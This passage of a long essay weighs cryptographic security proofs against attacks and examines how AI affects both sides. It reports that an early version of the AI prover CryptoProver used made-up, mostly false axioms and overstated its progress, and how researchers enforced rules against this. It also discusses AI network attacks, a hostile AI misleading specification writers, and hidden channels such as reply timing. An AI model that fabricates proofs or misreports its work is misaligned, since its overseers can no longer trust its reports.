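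Their third complaint was that the proofs are hard to check. Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption, in 1994, and Victor Shoup found a gap in the argument for its strongest security property only about seven years later. Other cryptographers then repaired the proof for the case that mattered most in practice, though with a looser reduction.

In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a faster variant of a key-agreement method that Menezes had helped to design. Krawczyk, a careful designer, removed a safety check from the original because his proof seemed to show that users could omit it. Menezes found errors in the proof, and attacks that the check would have stopped.

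Some theorists were furious. Oded Goldreich wrote in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to have to answer the claim that proofs were of limited relevance to cryptography, and he accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical mistakes and of misunderstanding the field. Ivan Damgård was milder, arguing in 2007 that theorists and practitioners often misread what a proof establishes and should think harder about it.

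The most useful reply is in Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell's textbook. They grant that a scheme with a security proof may still be insecure in the real world, but point out that the proof narrows down where the weakness can be. An attacker has to find a difference between the definition and reality, or solve the hard problem the proof relies on. The attacks on WPA2, SSH and SIKE fit this description, but the proof also has to be correct, and OCB2's was not.

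Theorists can also point to failures in cryptography designed without formal definitions or proofs. In 2000, cryptographers first defined what encryption that also detects tampering should achieve. Rogaway recalls that before then, people "routinely" solved the problem incorrectly. *How not to secure wireless sensor networks revisited* (2020) examines a more recent protocol that has fundamental flaws and whose designers gave neither a formal model nor a rigorous proof. The paper advises against repairing the protocol unless someone can supply a proof, since more flaws probably remain.

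Koblitz and Menezes could accept all of this, because they were mainly attacking the confidence people place in proofs, and OCB2 showed they were right about that. The 2016 survey *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* observes that only a few people check published security proofs in detail. If a proof is long and its few readers share the author's blind spots, the years it has stood are much weaker evidence that it is correct than they seem.

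### What machine checking has fixed

A computer can check every line of a long proof, however tedious. *On formal verification of arithmetic-based cryptographic primitives* (2009) reports that checking two classic proofs by machine required spelling out details that written proofs leave to the reader. The mistake in OCB2 was in such a detail. A proof checker would have required evidence that the component's rule always held, and no one could have provided it.

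Manuel Barbosa and colleagues were preparing a machine-checked proof for Dilithium, the basis of NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, when they found a gap in the published proofs for it and similar methods. In 2023 they published new proofs and showed that Dilithium still had its claimed level of security. The gap was the same type of error as in OCB2, but they found it before it did any damage. Another group produced a machine-checked proof for OAEP in 2011.

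A failed attempt at a security proof can expose a flaw in the design. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) describes an attempt to prove by machine the security of Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST withdrew in 2014 amid suspicions of a deliberate back door. The attempt led to a theorem that could not be proved, and that obstacle revealed the generator's weakness.

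The same paper links a security proof for another generator to the code that people run, and then to the compiled program. Such links matter because a compiler can keep every result the same and still introduce a leak. Barthe (2026) explains in *Formalization of Security* that the usual definition of a correct compiler does not require it to preserve security properties. Bugs like those in libcrux can also enter between the proved design and the finished software.

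Proof checkers are far less help with the other failures.

| Method | Proof or analysis | Break | What turned out to be false | Would a machine check of the same argument have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder | 1989 | 1995 | Every participant is honest | No |
| SSH's encryption | 2002 | 2009 | A half-received message reveals nothing | No |
| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | The component's rule always holds | Yes |
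| WPA2's handshake | 2005 | 2017 | Proving the key secret is enough | No |
| SIKE | 2017 | 2022 | The underlying problem is hard | No |

These cases illustrate different kinds of failure, so one "yes" in five doesn't show how common each kind is. Machine checking can also help indirectly with definitions, by making it easier to prove things about a richer model. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a machine-checked analysis of the repaired WPA2 that did include putting keys into use. A person working by hand would have struggled to keep track of so many possible sequences of messages. But Vanhoef and Piessens had already shown the researchers what to add.

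Writing these proofs has been slow, expert work. *ShannonProver* (2026), which describes an AI agent that helps write them, warns that cryptographers can't check proofs by hand as fast as they produce them. Even with the agent's help, the work begins with specifying the method and what would count as breaking it.

Someone has to judge whether that specification is the right one. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, describes the same difficulty on the attacker's side. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it to see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speedup that nobody can test so directly. A machine-checked proof helps, but often only a human expert can tell whether the theorem is worded correctly.

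## Whether stronger AI helps the prover or the attacker more

In most of the cases so far, people did both the attacking and the proving, but AI can now do a large share of both. Buterin expects defenders to end up better off once they have used AI to remove their bugs, while Ruthenis expects a superintelligence to find whatever the defenders missed. Who is right depends partly on what happens when both sides get stronger at once.

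### Attack first, defence later

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how an attacker's prospects change when attacker and defender both invest more. They concluded that, for software flaws, rising investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

If a country builds a wall along half of its border, an invader can walk round the end. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but leaves no gap, so it is worth far more than twice as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might well have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

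Their software model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker who puts in *A* units finds *A* flaws. A defender who puts in *D* units misses a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of them, so the attacker has *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days. As both sides increase their effort equally, the number of zero-days rises until each side has found half the flaws, then falls to zero when the defender has found them all.

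The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds if discoveries overlap more than chance would predict, or if effort brings diminishing returns.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so finding and fixing flaws hardly reduces the number attackers can use. The model gives the same result when effort is low. If a system has a thousand flaws and each side finds ten, they will have only 0.1 in common on average, so the defender's work achieves almost nothing. The disagreement is about what happens when each side can find 900 of the flaws.

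In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, the later, defensive phase is guaranteed to arrive if enough effort lets the defender cover every avenue of attack and covering an avenue closes it. Without these conditions, it might still arrive. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could cover every avenue in missile defence. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 80% of the time. Then 4% of the missiles get through, which is four out of 100 but 40 out of 1,000. If both sides keep adding missiles in the same ratio, more get through and the ship becomes less safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and attacks with pathogens for later work, so their result for software flaws may not hold for those.

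### A program with a hundred flaws

As an illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The attacker alone knows about a given flaw with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and so holds 100*p*(1 − *p*) zero-days on average. The chance that the attacker holds at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attacker knows, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
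|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | about 0.01 | 1% |

Someone who favors proofs will look at the middle column. Above 50%, every improvement in the shared technology helps the defender, and going from 50% to 99.9% cuts the attacker's stock by a factor of 250. Proofs can also reduce the number of flaws there are to find. If a proof rules out 70 of the 100 flaws, leaving 30, the attacker's chance of having at least one at 99% drops from 63% to 26%.

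Someone with an exploit-oriented outlook will focus on the right-hand column. A defender who finds 99% of all flaws has done superbly by today's standards, but the attacker still has a way in more often than not. Organisations also run many programs. If one runs fifty like this, the attacker has a 99% chance of having a flaw to exploit in at least one of them, even if the defender finds 99.9% of all flaws.

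Both readings are correct, but they assume that an attack needs different numbers of flaws. Suppose the attacker has to get through three such programs in turn. If the defenders have found 90% of the flaws, the extra layers make no practical difference, because the attacker almost certainly has a flaw in each program. At 99%, the attack succeeds a quarter of the time, and at 99.9%, less than once in a thousand. Dougherty's layers of defence would therefore do very little against a strong attacker until the defenders had found nearly all the flaws, after which the layers would help a great deal.

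Finding 99.9% of flaws may take less effort than it seems. If a search finds flaws at random, sometimes finding the same one again, going from 90% to 99% takes as much effort as finding the first 90%, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes that much again. Tripling the work is a serious burden for a human team, but a defender using an AI can run it for longer. However, some flaws are harder to find than others, and the defender's AI may never find the last few, however long it runs.

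### Shared tools, new code and slow patches

If both sides use the same AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the two searches are independent, the attacker will have nine zero-days on average, which are flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses. If the searches always give the same result for 80 of the flaws and are independent for the other 20, the average falls to 1.8.

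An attacker with a better AI than the defender's can find more of the flaws the defender missed. In the worst case, it finds all of them. If there are 100 flaws and the defender finds 90%, the attacker then has only ten, compared with nine when the two sides are equally good. The number of flaws the attacker has depends far more on how thorough the defender is than on how much better the attacker is.

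That conclusion depends on the number of flaws being fixed at 100, which is the first thing a hacker would dispute. Before 2018, nobody counting seL4's flaws would have included the way the processor runs instructions early. A superhuman attacker might recognise kinds of flaws that no defender had thought to look for, so the total would depend on how many kinds the attacker could think of.

New code also adds flaws. The average number open at any time equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open. If updates add ten flaws a month and each stays open for a month, about ten will be open at any time. If each stays open for only three days, about one will be. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defence would win decisively if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

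Finding a flaw doesn't protect a computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that the developers of the Linux kernel had patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks*. At that rate, an organisation that takes thirty days to install each fix has about a thousand known flaws unpatched at any time, compared with about 33 if it takes a day. A published fix shows attackers where to look, although many of these flaws would be useless to an outsider.

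### Mythos Preview and the Firefox bugs

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company offered it only to selected organisations, to help them fix their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the first to report results.

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Bruce Schneier is sceptical about the announcement but not the trend. He pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. If so, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders only a small head start. These findings also suggest that different models find many of the same flaws, which is good for defenders.

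Schneier expects the short term to be more dangerous, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it, and because owners can't or won't patch many systems. In the long run, he thinks AI will give defenders the advantage by checking all software for flaws as developers write it. As evidence, he cites the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview and fixed, so attackers can no longer use them.

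Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* draws the opposite lesson from the same browser. Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one month with Mythos and other models, more than in the previous fifteen months combined, and says that this "should terrify you". It argues that defenders will lose a race to find bugs, because they have to find them all and an attacker needs only one. Galois would prove critical software correct instead. Much like Tegmark and Omohundro, it accepts the hacker's premise that attackers have the advantage, but favours the mathematician's remedy of proof.

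We can't tell who is right from the number of bugs fixed, because nobody knows how many there were to begin with. If Firefox had 500, then 423 is about 85% of them, and the browser is well into the phase in which more effort helps the defender. If it had 5,000, then 423 is about 8%, and the browser is still near the start of the dangerous phase.

Defenders could estimate the total number of flaws by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, with 30 in common, then the first team found 60% of the second team's flaws. This suggests that it found about 60% of all the flaws, so the total is about 100. Two teams using similar AI would find too many of the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested collecting data on how much automated tools' discoveries overlap, which would now be well worth doing.

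### A hardened network for $168

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these networks without human help.

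AISI calls this network Zero Energy. Security experts had reviewed its design, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all eleven attempts it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

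The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, which is appropriate for judging whether the world is defensible, since a hostile AI wouldn't have them. The missing security team matters more, because five hours is long enough for people to respond if something alerts them.

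Twelve successes in twelve attempts show that the model can reliably beat this network, but not how many other networks it could beat. A design review is an expert's judgement rather than a proof, so the result is stronger evidence against careful conventional security than against verification.

On real software and hardware, the models still fail often. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security, gives these success rates on a set of challenges that require finding unknown flaws in real systems:

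| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model did much better than the older one, but neither broke the hardest targets. If Ruthenis is right, better models should break those too, and whether they do is one of the more useful results to watch.

OpenAI treats both Astra models as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and AISI says its own results support that. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

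Criminals have so far achieved less with AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

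Attackers who can get in through known weaknesses don't need zero-days. Over the summer, AI models from four companies got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Software proved correct would also have accepted those passwords and keys, because they were valid.

### What a proof costs in 2026

Signal relies on a cryptographic library called curve25519-dalek. The people who first verified it reported that this took three people five months of focused work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, August 2026) describes an AI system, CryptoProver, that wrote a new proof for the library in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99, without changing the code that people run. CryptoProver also verified a second library, chacha20, which nobody had verified before, in 15 minutes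 for $4.14.

Sun and colleagues warn against dividing five months by 11.4 hours. Before the 11.4 hours began, people had specified what each public function of the library must do, supplied trusted mathematical facts, divided up the work and chosen the order in which the AI should do it. The five months are also calendar time, not hours worked. The researchers also picked libraries that suited the method.

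An earlier version of CryptoProver showed why an AI's own report of success is weak evidence. After 52 hours and $1,452, it reported that it had finished 97.1% of the curve25519-dalek proof. The researchers then found that eleven of the proofs relied on axioms the AI had made up, ten of them false. One stated, in effect, that any string of bytes is the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five more proofs worked on their own but broke others.

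The AI had been told not to do either of these things. The researchers' software automatically enforced only one rule, that the AI must not change the specification, and the AI never broke it in 451 rounds. So the researchers made the software enforce the other rules too. They also began each task in a fresh session, because the fabrications they traced had all come from long ones. The same model then started over and proved correct versions of all eleven properties for $45. People can therefore manage an AI that cheats at proofs, as long as they have thought of the ways it might cheat.

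Microsoft is working on a larger scale with SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, which its developers are gradually rewriting in Rust. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, September 2026) reports proofs for 16,700 lines of this Rust code and of experimental additions to it. A tool called Aeneas translates the code into the language of Lean, a widely used proof checker. AI agents write the proofs, and Lean checks them.

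Early in the project, one part of one algorithm took the team about six months. By the time of the report, an agent wrote and verified a whole additional algorithm, including its specification, in about a week, and people spent a few days reviewing the work. Ho and colleagues estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of code. On seven hard proofs, a newer model was 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than a recent predecessor.

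For comparison, seL4's proof took about 20 person-years for 7,500 lines. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, that is $400 per line, roughly a hundred times the AI figure. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the AI figure seems to leave out human review and the years of work on the tools, and a kernel is harder to verify than a cryptographic algorithm. But correcting for these differences could shrink the gap a great deal and still leave AI cheaper.

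The SymCrypt proofs exposed three bugs. The first could make a hash function return some wrong bytes when a program requested its output in several pieces. The second was in an implementation of FrodoKEM, where a comparison shifted a number by 8 places instead of 16, which could have revealed information about a secret. The third was a wrong bound in a run-time check. Other people had independently found the first through testing and the third in an outside audit. Three bugs are far too few for an estimate, but this kind of overlap helps the defender.

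Like the earlier proofs, these have limits. Both teams proved that the code computes the right results, but not that it avoids leaking secrets through the time it takes to run. Microsoft's proofs also depend on the compiler, Aeneas and the descriptions of the processor's instructions being correct.

### What AI mathematics implies

Galois bases its optimism about proofs on AI's progress in mathematics. AI systems have helped solve several old problems posed by Paul Erdős and translated proofs by Fields Medal winners into Lean. Since then, AI has settled much more famous questions.

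Proving things about software mostly takes patience rather than the kind of new idea a famous problem may need. Microsoft's agents proved about 5,100 theorems, and proofs shorter than 100 lines made up more than half of the total proof text. An AI that can do research mathematics should find most of this easy. One of the few parts of the SymCrypt work that needed real mathematics was a proof that a sampling loop always ends, and an agent wrote its 1,400 lines in under an hour. Finding proofs will probably keep getting cheaper until the cost hardly affects anyone's decision to verify a program.

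Skill at proving things also helps attackers. When Microsoft's agent couldn't complete the proof about the hash function, it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. An attacker could run the same tools on any published code and keep the report secret. But a completed proof helps only the defender, who doesn't have to search that code for that kind of flaw again unless someone changes it.

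Mathematicians usually start from a short statement whose meaning everyone accepts, but verifiers have to write their own, called a specification. So AI's success at solving mathematical problems is little evidence that it can tell whether a specification captures what people need.

### Specifications, old code and adoption

The Linux kernel has roughly 40 million lines of code. At three dollars a line, proofs for all of it would cost $120 million. SymCrypt's algorithms average a little under 2,000 lines each, so if every 2,000 lines of the kernel also needed three days of expert review, the review would take about 270 person-years. Several companies could easily afford both the proofs and the review.

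Aeneas can't verify most of the kernel, because it works on Rust and most of the kernel is written in C. It also doesn't support programs that run several tasks at once, as a kernel does throughout. Tools may well overcome these limits, but specifications are a harder problem. Microsoft's team based its 2,800 lines of formal specification on about 25,700 lines of published standards, which expert committees had spent years refining. Hardly any other software has standards like these to work from. In Philipp's SPARK project, AI agents met every proof obligation, but the defects were in places where nobody had specified the correct output.

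Sun and colleagues call writing these requirements "the last major human task", and hope that AI will help with it too. This would save a lot of time, but a hostile AI could mislead people while helping.

Old code is slow to disappear even when a verified replacement exists. SymCrypt must still run on some platforms that have no Rust compiler, and most of its algorithms remain in C and assembly. Because Rust normally copies a library into each program that uses it, an urgent fix to the library may mean rebuilding all of those programs. The weaknesses in cryptography that AI companies disclosed in December pose the same problem, since replacing an encryption method everywhere takes years longer than finding a fault in it.

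Engineers also have to want the new code. Ho and colleagues say that earlier verification tools mostly generated code automatically, and that engineers distrusted it because they doubted they could maintain it. Microsoft's team therefore proves properties of code as programmers wrote it. Speed also matters. The Rust version of the hash function SHA-3 is 8% faster than the C version it replaces, but the Rust version of SHA-2, which is older and very common, is up to 40% slower than its C version. SHA-3 and ML-KEM are already part of SymCrypt, while the verified versions of SHA-2 and several other algorithms remain experimental.

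Dave Chismon of the NCSC, whose warning Martin reported in September, says that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses only a few hours if its AI crashes a server by mistake, but a hospital whose AI does so while installing a patch has disrupted its own systems. Managers will therefore want people to approve what the AI does, which will slow it to human speed.

How long the dangerous phase lasts will vary by system. Mozilla can send a fix to most Firefox users within days, so its browser could get through the phase quickly. A factory controller that nobody has updated since 2011 might stay in it until someone replaces the machine. In the eight months after April 2026, AI went from beating a small, weakly defended network to beating a hardened one. Very few owners of old equipment will have replaced it in that time, and attackers can choose which of the remaining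 machines to target first.

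## Defending what cannot be fully specified

Proofs about software are becoming easier to produce, but a hostile AI could also act through living things, machines, institutions and people's minds. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to protect all of these. They wanted proofs that biological designs were safe, and secure hardware to enforce rules that might one day encode basic human values. Two critics replied in 2024 that proofs could not cover all of this, although both think proofs are useful for software.

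### What a proof is about

Andrew Dickson made the longer argument in a LessWrong post. He starts from the fact that a proof draws conclusions from exact rules about symbols. A program consists of symbols, so a proof can describe it completely. Dickson says that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete rules of this kind, so a proof about a physical system is really about an approximate model of it.

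One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to make sure bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. The proof didn't cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of that risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

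Even with better rules, predicting what a system will do requires measuring its starting state. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, data for a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

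The gravest threats from AI, such as engineered viruses and mass deception, involve human bodies and minds. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against these threats are unlikely soon, even with AI's help. Human experts have spent millions of hours trying to model bodies and minds without fully succeeding, so AI that only matches experts may not succeed either. He expects the threats to arrive before a superintelligence that could.

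Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would supply the models. Much of the progress since then has been on proofs. AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades, and Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic code verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. This progress weakens the last step of Dickson's argument less than it might seem to, because finding out what a new virus does to people requires measurements, which proving a theorem does not.

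### Proving that DNA is safe for people

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a verifier proves an AI safe relative to a model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds objected that this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and working out whether each one is real.

The talk's main example was the 2023 proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in our bodies does, and a full proof would have to extend down to quantum chemistry.

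Hatfield-Dodds does support using AI to write verified software, alongside testing, experiments and monitoring. Hatfield-Dodds also maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users. The programmer states a property that should always hold, as a verifier would, and the tool searches for an input that breaks it, as an attacker would. For the sorting program, it would try many lists and report any that came back out of order or with a number missing. Hypothesis can miss rare failures, but programmers can use it without first writing a complete specification.

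### Bounds instead of predictions

Omohundro replied to Dickson that physics does have complete rules for everyday purposes, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience. Other readers answered that hardly anyone can use those rules to calculate how anything large behaves. For example, someone who knew only quantum theory could not predict the forms of ice that appear under high pressure.

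Omohundro's better point is that a proof can limit what a system does without predicting it. His example is a weight on an ideal spring. If the weight has mass *m*, speed *v* and distance *x* from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness *k*, the total energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

Because the spring pulls back with force *kx*, the total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² never changes. Since ½*mv*² can't be negative, ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*. With one joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. The proof doesn't require simulating the motion or knowing where the weight started. But it assumes that nobody pushes the weight, and an adversary might do so.

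*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) generalises this point, arguing that safety requires a model to be sound but not complete. Logicians call a model sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. A model that puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees can be sound without giving the exact temperature, whereas Dickson's full simulation of a human body would have to be nearly complete.

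Ammann also describes a way to avoid proving things about the distant future. An advanced AI controls the system while a simple backup stands ready to take over, and we only have to prove that the backup could still rescue the system a moment from now. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, its brakes can stop it in 75 metres, and its computer makes ten decisions a second. The AI can steer as it likes for the next two decisions, or 6 metres, as long as it doesn't speed up and at least 81 metres of road ahead will stay clear.

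This works for cars because a stopped car is usually safe. Disconnecting some customers can often protect a power grid. But there is no backup controller to stop a virus once it has begun to spread, so a guarantee covering only the next few moments is of little use there.

Hatfield-Dodds replied under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and informative. A model in which anything might happen is sound but uninformative, because it rules nothing out. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware", meaning a product announced but never delivered, and asked for a demonstration. The round of physical-systems projects that ARIA dropped might have provided one.

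Ammann herself limits the approach to non-chaotic fields that scientists understand well. She thinks it suits electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or anything that depends on what particular individuals do. Even a suitable field takes work to describe. One team in her programme interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain while building its models.

### A barrier instead of a body

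For biology, Ammann proposes limiting the proof to a narrow physical barrier, the surface of human cells. To show that a virus won't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on that surface and show that no pair lets the virus in. Each calculation would involve only a tiny patch of cell membrane, so nobody would have to simulate a person.

Suppose a virus has ten kinds of protein and human cells display 3,000. That makes 30,000 pairs, which is far more manageable than checking 36 trillion cells, but the check has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, and the errors are independent, it will reject about 95% of harmless viruses. To reject only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag at most about one pair in three million.

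Ammann accepts that a cautious check would block some useful gene therapies, and that the full system she has in mind is too hard to build today. That system would also prepare antibodies against possible threats and monitor the environment for them. The barrier idea answers Dickson's claim that predicting harm requires simulating a whole body. But it depends on the biological premise that a virus has to cross this barrier to harm anyone, and on chemistry accurate enough to judge each pair. A proof checker can't confirm either, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies, though to a much smaller model.

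### An approved order and a harmless one

Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out for itself which DNA is safe. But the 2023 paper is easy to read that way, so Hatfield-Dodds's criticism of it was fair. Omohundro's later version is easier to defend. In it, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and sign each one cryptographically, and the machine would refuse anything unsigned.

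It is one thing to prove that the machine runs only approved orders, and another to prove that an approved order is harmless. For the scheme to protect anyone, all of these claims have to be true:

| Claim | Field | How people could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses any order without a valid signature | Software | Formal verification |
| Nobody can forge a signature | Cryptography | A security proof and a problem assumed to be hard |
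| This machine runs that software, and nobody has tampered with it | Hardware | Inspection and tamper sensors |
| The machine makes exactly what the order specifies | Chemistry | Measurement |
| The approved sequence is harmless | Biology | Experiments, experience and judgement |

The first claim concerns the kind of software property that programmers have been proving for years, but it still takes care to get right. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) examines a system that checks DNA orders against a database of hazards. The first formal analysis of the system's main protocols showed that it authenticated in only one direction, so it did not verify who was communicating with the database. A programmer could understand and fix that weakness without knowing any biology, but no programmer can determine whether the database lists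 every hazard.

Dickson raised a problem with the third claim. A buyer with a valid proof still has to know that the proof describes the actual machine, down to the wiring. Ammann replied that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, but agreed that people would also have to trust the hardware. Omohundro would add sensors that erase the machine's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. In 2026 Ammann's revised thesis still listed this problem as needing more work.

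If the board mistakenly signs a harmful sequence, every verified machine in the world will make it on request. The board's good record on ordinary orders would be little evidence that it could catch an order that a superhuman AI had designed to look harmless. The board could reduce the risk by approving only sequences that people have long used safely, but that would block a lot of research. Hatfield-Dodds similarly asked advocates of proof to write a specification for a biology laboratory that prevents dangerous outcomes without preventing the work of a researcher such as Kevin Esvelt.

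### Bridges and locks

Omohundro points out that the world's roughly five million bridges rarely collapse. Engineers can evidently make physical things dependable without modelling every atom, and a computer could check that each new design follows their rules. Another reader objected that those rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and still make it collapse.

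Omohundro agreed, and took this as a reason to demand stronger guarantees. He argued that today's standards were set for today's attackers, so they will have to rise as AI makes attackers stronger. But the need for stronger guarantees doesn't show that they are possible.

Some proofs about physical systems exist. In 2015 researchers published a partial verification of ACAS X, a system now in use that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They assumed that aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. Those assumptions are reasonable in ordinary flying, but an attacker might try to make them false.

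A mechanical lock is a simpler test. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), which shares its title with Tegmark's later talk, suggests designing a lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds bet Ben Goldhaber $10,000 to $1,000 that it wouldn't work. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has both verified such a design and built at least three copies. If someone has, and experts try to pick the lock and fail, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027.

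At those odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is one in eleven. After about six months with no relevant project started, he put his chance below 10%. If nobody builds the lock, that will mostly show a lack of effort rather than a failed design. The bet also shows how hard it is to write even a small physical specification. Other readers immediately began asking what counts as picking a lock, and the two sides appointed an arbiter to settle disputes.

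### Votes and minds

Goldhaber and Omohundro also want to formalise voting, money and contracts. A reader with experience in cryptography doubted that anyone could specify what a good society does, since cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler things. Omohundro answered that, for now, he wants proofs that a mechanism such as a voting rule works as its designers intended.

Proof can do for institutions what it does for the DNA machine. It can show that a computer counts each valid vote exactly once, but not that the voters knew what they were voting for. Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of requiring "proof of humanness" before anyone can post in the media has the same limit. It could show that a person posted a message, but that person might be repeating an argument an AI had persuaded them to believe.

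Ammann proposes a more promising way to protect minds, by limiting how much an AI can communicate. Suppose the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It can then choose only whether to give the answer or withhold it, so each reply carries at most one bit of hidden information. A thousand replies could carry no more than 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. As with the cell membrane, people could reason about this barrier without modelling what lies behind it.

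Nobody knows how many bits it takes to manipulate a person, though, and the AI could send extra bits by varying how long it takes to reply. Most useful work also has many acceptable answers. Ammann would let the AI choose among several and limit the information that choice can carry, but a choice among possible essays carries far more than one bit. This protection therefore suits an AI that answers narrow technical questions, but it does not protect people who talk freely with a chatbot.

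### Doubting proof without expecting defeat

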